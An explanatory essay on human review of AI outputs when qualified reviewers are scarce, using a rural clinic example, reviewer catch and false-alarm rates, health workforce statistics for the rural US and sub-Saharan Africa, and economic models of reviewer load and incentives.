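# Human oversight of AI where expert reviewers are scarce

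## What human review of AI assumes

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it would otherwise cause harm. It mostly takes the form of review. A reviewer (some authors write "verifier") is a person who checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. An arrangement has a human in the loop if that person must approve the output, or can change it, before anyone acts on it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend a human in the loop for medical AI, according to Toro-Tobon's *Clinician in the loop* (2026). The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describe the idea as "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

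Human review of AI requires people who can check its outputs. Verifier scarcity means that more outputs need checking than reviewers with enough time and expertise can check. Academic publishing has the same problem. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), a position paper, uses the term "verification scarcity" for new research arriving faster than other researchers can verify it.

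In a hypothetical but ordinary rural clinic, a nurse and a clinical officer (a clinician with shorter training than a physician) see the patients. Both are front-line health workers, meaning they give care with little or no access to a physician. After each visit, an AI system turns their notes into a care plan with a diagnosis, drugs and doses, tests to order and a follow-up date. A physician must sign every plan. She covers three clinics and visits this one on Tuesdays, when she has four hours to review about 120 plans. By then, a patient who came the previous Wednesday has either waited six days for treatment or gone home with an unsigned plan.

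### Counting what a reviewer does

The physician can sign or refuse a plan, and the plan can be sound or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose, using invented counts, that she reviews 1,000 plans over about two months and 50 of them contain an error that could hurt someone.

| | Physician signs | Physician refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound | 912 (correct approval) | 38 (false alarm) | 950 |
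| Plan is wrong | 20 (missed error) | 30 (correct refusal) | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer stops, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Both are needed, since a reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. The overall percentage of correct decisions is misleading, because this physician decides correctly on 942 of 1,000 plans, while a colleague who signs every plan unread is correct on 950.

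More than half of the plans she refuses are sound, and the staff who have to redo them will notice. The ratio gets worse when the AI system makes fewer errors. If only 10 plans in 1,000 are wrong, then at the same two rates she catches 6 errors and refuses about 40 sound plans.

The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one error depends on the work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with scientific discovery, where AI systems produce many candidate solutions, few of them valid. The goal is to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping false rejections of valid ones under a fixed limit and minimising expert effort. The limit makes sense when a single false alarm may discard the only good result. In the clinic, nearly all plans are sound. A false alarm there usually leads to some rework and a delay, while a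 missed error may kill a patient, so a physician should tolerate many false alarms.

However, a reviewer also has to consider the consequences for herself. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's assessment may put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it means extra documentation, reassuring the patient and justifying the decision, and if the tool is right, the clinician is liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis. Approval is therefore easier and less risky for the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, offers a design rule for this problem: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance."

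In everyday use, nobody can fill in the row for wrong plans, because a missed error looks like a correct approval until the harm shows, and often after that too. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of review capacity, Naito (2026) points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect, so a system can appear better when its reviewer catches fewer errors. One way around this is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real items and see whether the reviewer stops them.

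### Four conditions for a real check

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, in a commentary from a collaboration between Duke Health in the United States and Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the four conditions they set:

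- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- practical ability to intervene.

For the physician at the clinic, knowing the system means knowing where its drafts tend to go wrong. It might, for example, leave out drugs that the nurse recorded only on paper. Medical school does not teach this. AMIA observes that hospitals expect clinicians to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it at the bedside, although their years of training are in medicine, not computation.

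Reviewers can have formal authority to change a decision but be unable to use it in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisors were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

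The ability to intervene depends largely on timing and reach. A physician who meets the other three conditions but spots a mistake on Tuesday is too late if the patient started the wrong drug the previous Wednesday. Reach matters when errors repeat. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors aggregate results and has the system retrained or withdrawn. The clinic's physician can correct the same dosing error on ten plans in a row and still have no way to get the software changed.

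Because the conditions depend on one another, failing to meet one can be enough to defeat the check. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, build on the same four conditions and narrow the question to whether one named reviewer can carry out one particular check. The answer may differ from line to line of the same care plan. The physician can judge whether a dose of insulin is right, while the nurse may know whether the patient has anywhere cold to keep it, which the file may not show. Atiku and colleagues found a similar pattern in public Reddit discussions, mostly among nurses, about sending patients home from hospital, newborns in particular. What staff needed to know was partly in the records and partly known to families and colleagues at the bedside. These accounts are unverified, and none describes AI in use for newborn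 discharge, but they show that the four conditions are incomplete, because a reviewer can know the system well and still lack the facts of the case.

The list also omits motive. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) requires the overseer to have "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019 and sent people debt notices. Staff understood the notices and could in theory have stopped them, but management set targets for volume, and many employees passed the notices on without checking them properly.

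*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of the nursing literature, notes that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight. Three terms describe ways that review can fail even when the reviewer signs. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own search and judgment. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more approval requests. These problems can occur separately. A physician who signs 120 plans by phone from another town is rubber-stamping even if she distrusts the software, and one who reads every line can still show automation bias by accepting the draft's diagnosis instead of forming her own.

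### Too few people, too little time, too little expertise

Expert review can be scarce because there are too few reviewers, because they have too little time for each item, or because the available reviewers lack the expertise. These shortages look alike from the outside, so it is easy to choose the wrong remedy.

Human review assumes, most simply, that reviewers have enough time. Naito argues that review can be substantive only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time one proper review takes, does not exceed the reviewer time available. If a care plan needs five minutes, 120 plans need ten hours, and the physician has four. She can review 48 plans properly and leave 72 unreviewed, or give each plan two minutes. More reviewers, on site or remote, would close this gap, as would requiring a physician's signature on fewer plans. Naito doubts that hiring can keep up in fields such as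 patent examination, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. He exempts diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of patients limits the number of outputs. Hiring could therefore solve the clinic's problem in principle, if a physician is available to hire.

Even where reviewers are plentiful, a quota can leave them little time per item. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when an examiner's promotion brings fewer hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less skilled, so the lost time is probably the cause. Adding staff under the same quota would not give each application more time, so the remedy is to change the quota or protect the time. How much time is enough depends on the judgment involved. EDPS distinguishes between confirming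 that a photograph shows a person driving and deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

AI drafting tends to worsen the shortage of time, because plans for its use count the hours saved on writing but not the hours spent checking. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, gives the example of a 20-page report that takes seconds to generate and hours to validate. Fluent text used to be modest evidence that its author had taken care, but an AI system produces it whether or not the content is right. Bara warns that AI-generated work gets less scrutiny because it is polished.

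Extra time does not make up for a lack of expertise. A nurse with a whole afternoon to review a plan that changes a child's epilepsy drugs may still be unable to tell whether the change is right. Bara calls the general problem a "validation paradox", in which organisations bring in AI to relieve their most skilled people but need those people's skills to check what it produces. Sterz and colleagues note the related irony that developers often build a system to do better than human experts, who then become its overseers.

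Expertise is also slow to replace. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of which parts of a job AI takes over, distinguishes producing a first version of something from judging whether it is correct. If people learn to judge by producing, a clinic that lets software write all its care plans also removes the practice that turns junior clinicians into competent reviewers. The supply of reviewers would fall only years later, when those juniors should have become seniors. Gan presents this as an untested prediction. The remedies for missing expertise are to train people (which takes years), to send hard cases to someone who already has the expertise, or to limit the AI system to work that the people on site can check.

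### When checking is easier than doing

That last remedy works because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than producing it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes between bounded and unbounded checks. A bounded check confirms an answer locally and with little effort, without redoing the work. For example, a student who could not solve a differential equation can substitute a proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides agree. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. Deciding whether an equation is a suitable model of a growing population takes roughly the competence needed to build the model, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

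Software has unusually many bounded checks because a program can test another program's output. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason AI agents do well at programming. They contrast programming with law, where a qualified practitioner has to verify the work. Whether a check is bounded also depends on the form of the output. Proof-checking software can check a mathematical proof written in a language it can read, but a mathematician has to check the same proof if it is written in ordinary prose.

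A care plan contains both kinds, so it can pass every bounded check and still treat the wrong disease. The clinical officer can check a dose against the child's weight and a printed table, and check the drugs against a list of combinations to avoid. If the draft diagnosis is malaria, a rapid blood test will usually confirm it or rule it out within half an hour, if the clinic has tests in stock. But there is no table or test for deciding whether tiredness and weight loss in a 60-year-old call for an urgent referral, or whether a plan with four return visits suits someone who lives a day's walk away.

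Gan gives a formula for how this affects capacity. Let *m* be the share of checking that a mechanical test can handle, and *c* the fraction of the remaining load that the available reviewers can cover. The share of outputs that get checked is then *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*. If *m* is 0.2 and reviewers can cover half their load, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the AI system then doubles its output and the staff stays the same, *c* drops to 0.25 and the checked share to 40%. If *m* is 1, the share stays at 100% however much the system produces. The formula overstates coverage for the clinic because it assumes that a mechanical test is enough for some outputs, while every care plan needs a human judgment as well as a dose check. The share of plans that get a complete review is therefore just *c*, which is half at first and a quarter after output doubles.

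Osano's rule is that students may hand over to AI only what they can verify themselves. Under that rule, the clinic's nurse and clinical officer could act on the system's dose calculations, which they can check themselves, on any day of the week. They would still have to wait until Tuesday to act on any diagnosis that a test can't confirm.

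## How few reviewers there are in rural and low-income health care

The Commonwealth Fund estimates that 45% of rural counties in the United States have five or fewer primary care physicians and that 199 have none, so one physician covering three clinics is a plausible example. Workforce statistics give only an upper limit on the supply of AI reviewers, because the clinicians they count also have patients to see.

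### The rural United States

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, projects a national shortage of 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038 in its *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025). Supply would meet 95% of demand in metropolitan areas and 42% elsewhere, according to Advisory Board's summary of HRSA's projections, *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026).

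The national total is unstable. A year earlier, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a shortage of 187,130 physicians in 2037, about 46,000 more than the later edition. The rural figure barely changed between the two editions, from 40% to 42%, so the gap between urban and rural areas is the more reliable finding.

The gap is smaller in primary care, but uneven. HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects that in 2038 the supply of primary care physicians will meet 61% of demand outside metropolitan areas and 83% within them. The figures are 71% and 76% for family doctors, and 47% and 87% for general internists, who treat adults and often manage several chronic illnesses at once.

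The numbers of physicians per head in 2022 show the same pattern. The figures below for general specialties come from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC)'s *Summary of "Rethinking Rural Health"*. Those for the other four specialties come from *Supply, Distribution, and Access to Cardiologists, Neurologists, Oncologists, and Pulmonologists* (Burchim, Evans and colleagues, 2025).

| Physicians per 100,000 people, 2022 | Rural | Urban | Source |
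|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 37 | 31 | AAMC |
| Internal medicine | 10 | 37 | AAMC |
| Psychiatry | 3 | 15 | AAMC |
| Cardiology | 2.6 | 7.3 | Burchim and colleagues |
| Oncology | 2.2 | 6.6 | Burchim and colleagues |
| Neurology | 1.1 | 4.1 | Burchim and colleagues |
| Pulmonology | 0.9 | 1.4 | Burchim and colleagues |

Family doctors are the exception to this shortage, and they can review much of what an AI system would write in a rural clinic. But a plan that changes a child's epilepsy drugs may need review by a neurologist, and rural areas have about one for every 90,000 people. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of rural neurologists per person fell by 17% and pulmonologists by 41%, while oncologists rose by 20%.

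According to the AAMC, rural patients on traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, averaged 8.7 specialist claims each in 2021, compared with 10.2 for urban patients. Many rural patients presumably travel to see specialists, and a specialist who sees a patient in the city twice a year is not at the local clinic to approve what its software drafts between visits.

Nurses are scarce too, though less so. HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) projects a 24% shortage of registered nurses outside metropolitan areas in 2028, compared with 5% inside them. If nurses keep qualifying and leaving at past rates, the shortages would narrow to 11% and 2% by 2038. For nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe, the agency projects that national supply will be 175% of demand in 2038, but warns that their distribution remains the main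 problem. Whether the rural United States has enough reviewers therefore depends partly on whether hospitals accept a nurse practitioner's review in place of a physician's.

The rural shortage of health workers is worse in occupations that require longer training. AJMC's *Every Health Care Occupation Is Scarcer in Rural America* (2026) reports on a study of census survey data from 2019 to 2023, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Nonmetropolitan areas had 44% fewer patient-facing health workers per head than metropolitan ones. They had 18% fewer nursing assistants per head, 43% fewer advanced practice nurses and 69% fewer physicians. The overall figure of 44% understates the shortage of reviewers, because physicians, who are best able to judge a diagnosis, are the scarcest of these workers.

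Radiologists already review AI output, confirming or rejecting the suspected fractures and tumours that software marks on scans. HRSA counted 33,776 radiologists in patient care in 2023, or about ten per 100,000 people. Its 2024 projections showed supply meeting 82% of demand in 2037. HRSA's newer projections show a shortage of radiologists in 2038, as they do for all but five specialties, according to Advisory Board. Radiology suits remote review because a hospital can send a scan anywhere and the radiologist rarely needs to examine the patient. A nurse's note about a tired 60-year-old is much harder to judge remotely.

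### Sub-Saharan Africa and other low-income regions

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averages 3.9 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The African figure equals one physician for roughly 3,300 people. In the United States, HRSA treats 3,500 people per primary care physician as the minimum adequate ratio. Sub-Saharan Africa's supply of physicians of all specialties is therefore close to the level at which an American district counts as short of primary care doctors alone.

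For a rough estimate, suppose each of the 3,300 people visits a clinic twice a year, an AI system drafts a care plan each time, and the physician needs five minutes to check it. She would spend 550 hours a year on review, or almost 14 working weeks of 40 hours. At the OECD ratio, review would take about 43 hours a year. Where physicians cluster in cities, rural physicians would spend more time on review than the 550-hour average.

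The shortage extends well beyond physicians. The African region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, although their number grew from 4.3 million in 2018 to 5.72 million in 2024 (WHO, *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*, 2026). WHO expects the region to be 5.85 million workers short in 2030, more than half of the projected global shortage of 11 million. In August 2026 the region's health ministers promised 3 million additional workers by 2035, which would fill about half of the gap projected for 2030 (WHO, *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers*, 2026).

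Part of this shortage comes from a lack of paid jobs. In 2024 about 943,000 trained health workers in the region were unemployed, and WHO estimates that governments could close the workforce gap by spending roughly four US dollars more per person per year. Its announcement does not break the unemployed down by profession, so it is unclear how many of them could judge a diagnosis. Still, the figure matters for any plan that assumes the lack of reviewers can't be changed, because some potential reviewers are already trained and looking for work.

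### Who checks when no physician is there

In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and, as Agweyu and colleagues note, often face complex decisions about diagnosis and treatment without access to senior advice. In Nigeria, community health extension workers fill a similar role in primary care clinics. When a clinic uses an AI system to supply the advice a senior colleague would have given, the health worker who needed the advice also has to check it.

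Poor countries have far fewer doctors and nurses per person than rich countries, but more community health workers. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates the number of health workers in 204 countries and territories. The least developed group of countries has 3.8 doctors, 9.9 nurses and 9.9 community health workers per 10,000 people, while the most developed group has 33.7 doctors, 100.9 nurses and 0.4 community health workers. Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest density in the world of every health profession except community health workers. If a rule required a person to check AI advice, that person would in many places be a nurse or a community health worker.

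These workers can check doses, and they may also know things that aren't in the file, such as that a patient stopped taking the tablets a month ago. They mainly lack someone to ask when the plan looks odd but they can't say why, so a nurse who doubts a plan must either follow advice she distrusts or overrule it on her own authority.

A distant supervisor could fill this gap. Burchim and colleagues interviewed 18 leaders of rural health systems in the United States about how their patients reach specialists. The leaders most often mentioned visiting specialists, followed by referral to a larger town, specialists based in the community, telehealth, and primary care clinicians who manage the patient with a specialist's support. A visiting specialist can review only the work that has accumulated since the last visit. Telehealth and specialist support can work the same day if the specialist answers.

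Channels for remote advice already exist. Medicare patients had 6.7 million telehealth visits in 2024, according to HRSA, down from 28.3 million in the first year of the pandemic but about seven times the number in the year before it. However, video links can only redistribute reviewers' time. If the supply of physicians in metropolitan areas meets only 95% of demand there, cities have no spare physicians on average, and each hour of remote review for a rural clinic is an hour taken from other patients. Remote review may still be worthwhile, because reading a difficult plan takes much less time than seeing the patient.

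### Testing and monitoring AI in small hospitals

Someone also has to decide whether an AI system is good enough to buy, and then has to monitor it, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Before purchase, a hospital can run the system on its own past records and compare the output with what turned out to be true, first for all patients to measure accuracy, then for separate groups to check for bias. After purchase, it has to repeat the comparison because patients, staff habits and the software change. This work requires a data analyst, clinicians with time to settle disputed cases, and usable records.

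*Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025), a policy paper for the National Rural Health Association, says that small rural hospitals often have limited capacity for such work. It describes rural areas as short of IT staff, legal counsel, research ethics boards and arrangements for governing data. Many rural hospitals also have record systems that cannot exchange data with others. The paper argues for public funding and does not measure how common each gap is, but the list is plausible for hospitals where, as it notes, staff already play several roles.

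Local testing matters more for these hospitals than for large urban ones. Rural patients are often older and have more complicated illnesses, and the data used to build AI models contain relatively few of them. Many tools are also designed for the staffing and pace of a city hospital. Good results at a university hospital are therefore weak evidence that a tool will work well at a rural one.

A small hospital may have too few patients to judge an AI tool's accuracy, even if it employs an analyst. Suppose a vendor says its tool misses 10% of cases of some disease, but the tool misses 20% among a particular hospital's patients. With 30 confirmed cases a year, the hospital should expect six misses instead of three. But a tool with a 10% miss rate would produce six or more misses in about one year out of 14, and a tool with a 20% miss rate would produce three or fewer in about one year out of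 eight. A hospital with 600 cases a year would expect 120 misses instead of 60, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

By pooling their results, twenty small hospitals could reach 600 cases and share one analyst. Huang and colleagues recommend regional collaboration and partnerships with universities. But pooling requires hospitals to exchange data, which many of them can't yet do, and an average over twenty hospitals can hide a fault that affects only one, perhaps because it records drug doses in an unusual way. Huang and colleagues also propose that rural hospitals set up AI review boards with clinicians, IT specialists and patient advocates. At a small hospital, the clinicians on the board would be the same people who review the outputs and see the patients.

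Better-resourced institutions may neglect monitoring as well. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and early testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The post does not name the review, so readers cannot tell from it how the reviewers chose the studies. Its title also overstates the evidence. A study that ends soon after launch may have no reason to describe later monitoring, and a hospital may monitor a tool without publishing the fact. The result suggests that researchers rarely document long-term oversight, but it does not prove that hospitals abandon it.

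### When the alternative is no care

The lack of clinicians is also the main reason to bring AI into these places. Huang and colleagues argue that hospital closures and persistent staff shortages make AI more necessary in rural areas. They say the tools have shown promise in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, where rural patients have little access to specialists. On this view, an AI system should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none, rather than with a specialist who isn't there.

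Health workers in the African region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, according to WHO, so only about one patient in four gets both. A tool that misdiagnosed 20% of patients would do worse than a good specialist but better than many clinics do now. Requiring a physician's signature can do harm if a patient with pneumonia waits six days for approval of an antibiotic that the clinical officer would have prescribed at once.

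The argument is sound, but only if it compares AI with the care patients would otherwise get. Agweyu and colleagues report that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions that health care could have treated occur among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, the alternative to AI is a clinician working unaided, so the tool has to improve on that clinician's decisions. A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics compared clinicians working with and without an AI tool and found no significant difference in treatment failures. The case for AI is stronger where there is no clinician at all, but those places also have no one to notice its mistakes.

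Average accuracy doesn't settle the comparison either. A tool could be right more often than the clinical officer and still make a rare kind of error that a clinical officer never would, such as a tenfold overdose. A human check for that one error might take seconds and save most of the lives at stake. A tool that is accurate in one country may also be less accurate in another. Agweyu and colleagues point out that language models are trained mostly on data from high-income health systems and may be poorly suited to local diseases, record-keeping and resources. Showing that a tool beats unaided care in a particular district requires evidence from that district or one like it, and gathering that evidence requires some of the experts who are already scarce.

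A health ministry can afford AI advice long before it can afford people to check it, which makes it tempting to skip human review. The model behind the Kenyan system cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building the system and supervising its use. Poor access to care justifies a lower standard of review than a city hospital would accept, such as having a clinical officer check the advice instead of a physician. It does not justify skipping checks that local staff can make, or deploying a tool without measuring whether patients do better.

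Patients may use AI even if it is withheld from their clinic. Huang and colleagues warn that people with poor access to care may turn to consumer chatbots for medical advice. No nurse or clinical officer sees the advice these patients get.

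## How review capacity runs out and how it can be allocated

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how much they have to check and how many of them there are. Naito compares the two, and reviewer load expresses that comparison as a single number. It is the number of items per day multiplied by the minutes a proper review takes, divided by the reviewer minutes available per day. When the load is above 1, either a backlog grows or reviewers spend less time on each item than a proper review takes.

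### Skimming everything or reading a few drafts properly

In an invented example, an AI system drafts 120 care plans a day for a group of clinics, and one physician has 120 minutes a day to check them. Six of the drafts (5%) are wrong each day. A proper review takes six minutes, so the load, or review time needed divided by time available, is 120 × 6 ÷ 120 = 6. If the physician spends six minutes on each draft, she finishes 20 a day and leaves 100 unreviewed. After five days, the backlog would take her another 25 days to clear. If she signs every draft on the day it arrives, she has one minute for each.

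Which choice catches more errors depends on how quickly she can find them. Suppose the probability that she catches the error in a wrong draft within *t* minutes is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−*t*/2)). She would catch 35% of errors with one minute per draft and 86% with six, but never more than 90%, because some errors cannot be found from the draft alone. She would catch about 2.1 of the 6 errors by spending one minute on every draft. If she instead spent six minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen drafts, she would catch about 0.9, because those drafts contain only one error on average.

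The ranking reverses if she needs two minutes to take in the patient's history and catches no errors before that. She then catches none by skimming, but still catches about 0.8 in 20 careful reviews. In both cases she does much better if she uses a risk score to choose which drafts to read. The last row below assumes that 70% of the errors are in the 20 drafts she chooses this way.

| How the physician spends 120 minutes | Errors caught, of 6 | Errors caught if the first two minutes catch nothing |
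|---|---|---|
| 1 minute on every draft | 2.1 | 0 |
| 6 minutes on 20 random drafts | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 minutes on the 20 riskiest drafts | 3.6 | 3.3 |

A clinic can't tell from its ordinary records which column applies to it. It could find out by timing reviewers on drafts that contain errors planted on purpose.

Waits can be long even at a load below 1, because drafts arrive in bunches. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is load ÷ (1 − load) times the length of a review. With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 6 minutes at a load of 0.5 and 54 minutes at 0.9.

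### Why better AI can leave more harm

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes per draft can still do more harm if people use it for more drafts. Suppose the error rate halves to 2.5% while volume triples to 360 drafts a day. The number of errors rises from 6 to 9 a day, so harm would rise by half if the physician caught the same share as before. But her 120 minutes now allow only 20 seconds per draft, so she catches about 14% of the errors and misses about 7.8 a day instead of 3.9. Without more reviewer time, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.25%, a quarter of its original level, to bring missed errors back to 3.9 a day.

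Whether this is worse depends on what the extra drafts are for. If they bring care to 240 more patients a day, the share of patients with a missed error falls from 3.2% to 2.2%, and the additional patients may be far better off than they would be without care. If they are extra documents about the same 120 patients, those patients face twice as many missed errors. Naito argues for judging oversight by the absolute number of serious failures in fields where errors are severe. That standard is hard to defend for a clinic, because it would count against treating more people.

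The paradox applies more strongly in fields where anyone can submit work. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the increase to AI drafting.

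Hiring doesn't delay overload for long when load grows this way. Naito calculates that if load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and a one-off 95% cut in load postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works better, since halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left if capacity stays fixed. These results follow from compound growth and aren't specific to AI, but nobody has measured how fast reviewer load is growing in any particular institution.

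More accurate AI may not shorten each review much. Naito distinguishes judging an output from responding to it, which can involve revising a treatment plan or writing a reasoned rejection. If an accurate system produces a larger number of acceptable referrals, someone has more referrals to arrange.

### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

In *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that careful human checking becomes more expensive as AI improves, because reviewers must put effort into checking outputs that are almost always right. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer may then rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

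*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, an AI system errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes more effort is more likely to correct the error. The employer can't observe effort, so pay depends on whether the final output is right. Effort therefore affects the reviewer's pay only when the AI errs, which is rare. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as *p* falls.

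In the invented example, suppose the physician dislikes six minutes of careful reading as much as losing 6 dollars, and gets a bonus for every draft that turns out right. At an error rate of 5%, careful reading raises her chance of the bonus by about 4.3 percentage points, so the bonus must be about 140 dollars to make the reading worthwhile for her. At an error rate of 0.5%, it must be about 1,400 dollars. The clinics would pay it on nearly every draft, including all those the AI got right without her help.

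Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, also require unlimited pay as *p* approaches zero. However, the minimum pay they prove necessary for these schemes rises only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a risk-neutral reviewer, going from a 5% to a 0.5% error rate raises that minimum by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. The paradox could therefore be mild under a well-designed scheme at the error rates AI systems have in practice.

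Their remedy is to seed some drafts with errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If one draft in 20 contains a seeded error, a bonus of about 140 dollars per catch makes careful reading worthwhile again and costs the clinics an average of about 6 dollars per draft. This cost stays the same however accurate the AI becomes. The seeded errors have to resemble the AI's own mistakes, or reviewers may learn to tell the two apart. In a clinic, someone also has to remove the seeded errors before a nurse acts on the plan.

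The theory fits salaried physicians less well than the data labellers whom Yin and colleagues use as their main example. Their model has no negative payments, such as a penalty for each missed error. Such a penalty would have the same effect as the bonus and cost far less, because the reviewer would seldom have to pay it. Malpractice claims are penalties of this kind, usually much larger than 1,400 dollars. A physician who expected every missed error to lead to a claim would have ample reason to read carefully. But many errors are never discovered, and fear of a claim can also lead her to reject sound drafts.

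The model also assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers workers who misjudge the AI's ability and base their effort on that judgment. A reviewer who overrates a mediocre system may stop checking it long before it is accurate enough to justify that.

Some experimental evidence supports the premise that people try less hard with better AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* modelled this trade-off and studied recruiters who assessed résumés with AI advice. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice. The result doesn't establish that pay was why recruiters tried less hard, and approval fatigue can set in whatever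 the pay.

Bastani and Cachon's most useful suggestion for a clinic choosing an AI system is that one with predictable strengths and weaknesses is easier to oversee than one whose rare failures could occur on any task, because reviewers know where to look.

### Verification as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect cheap computing to make AI output abundant, so that growth depends on how much of that output people can verify. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage, times the time it takes for the truth to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. The truth emerges in milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects and in years for a venture capital investment. Firms pay for verification only when it costs less than their budget for it. When it costs more and automation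 is cheap, they deploy the AI unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert reviewers in health care, finance and defence, where legal liability raises the budget for review, and to skip them where harm is diffuse and nobody pays for it. This is plausible for a hospital that can recruit, but in a district without a neurologist, a bigger budget may only draw one away from another district.

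Catalini and colleagues' prediction that expert review will become unaffordable depends on how fast pay rises with experience. Suppose a reviewer with twice the experience needs half the time for each check. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, she earns 2.8 times as much per hour and each check costs 41% more. If pay rises with the square root of experience, each check costs 29% less. They assume a steep relationship like the first one but don't estimate it.

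Multiplying by the time it takes to learn the true outcome is also questionable. A radiologist can read a screening mammogram in about a minute, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Catalini and colleagues reply that the expert's fee covers responsibility for the outcome as well as inspection time. That may explain what a firm pays, but it has little bearing on how many mammograms one radiologist can read.

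Part of the scarcity follows from their definitions. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a software test, they count it as execution rather than human verification. Human verification therefore includes only what machines can't do, so it will look scarce however much checking machines take over.

Loss of skill also threatens the supply of reviewers. Catalini and colleagues, like Gan, expect automation to remove the junior work through which people become experts. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models what share of cases people must handle themselves to keep their skills. In the model, this share rises as AI gets more reliable, because there are fewer failures to learn from. The model estimates that radiologists would need to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from a machine. Nobody has tested this figure, but if it is even roughly right, much of the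 time that AI appears to save would have to go to practice.

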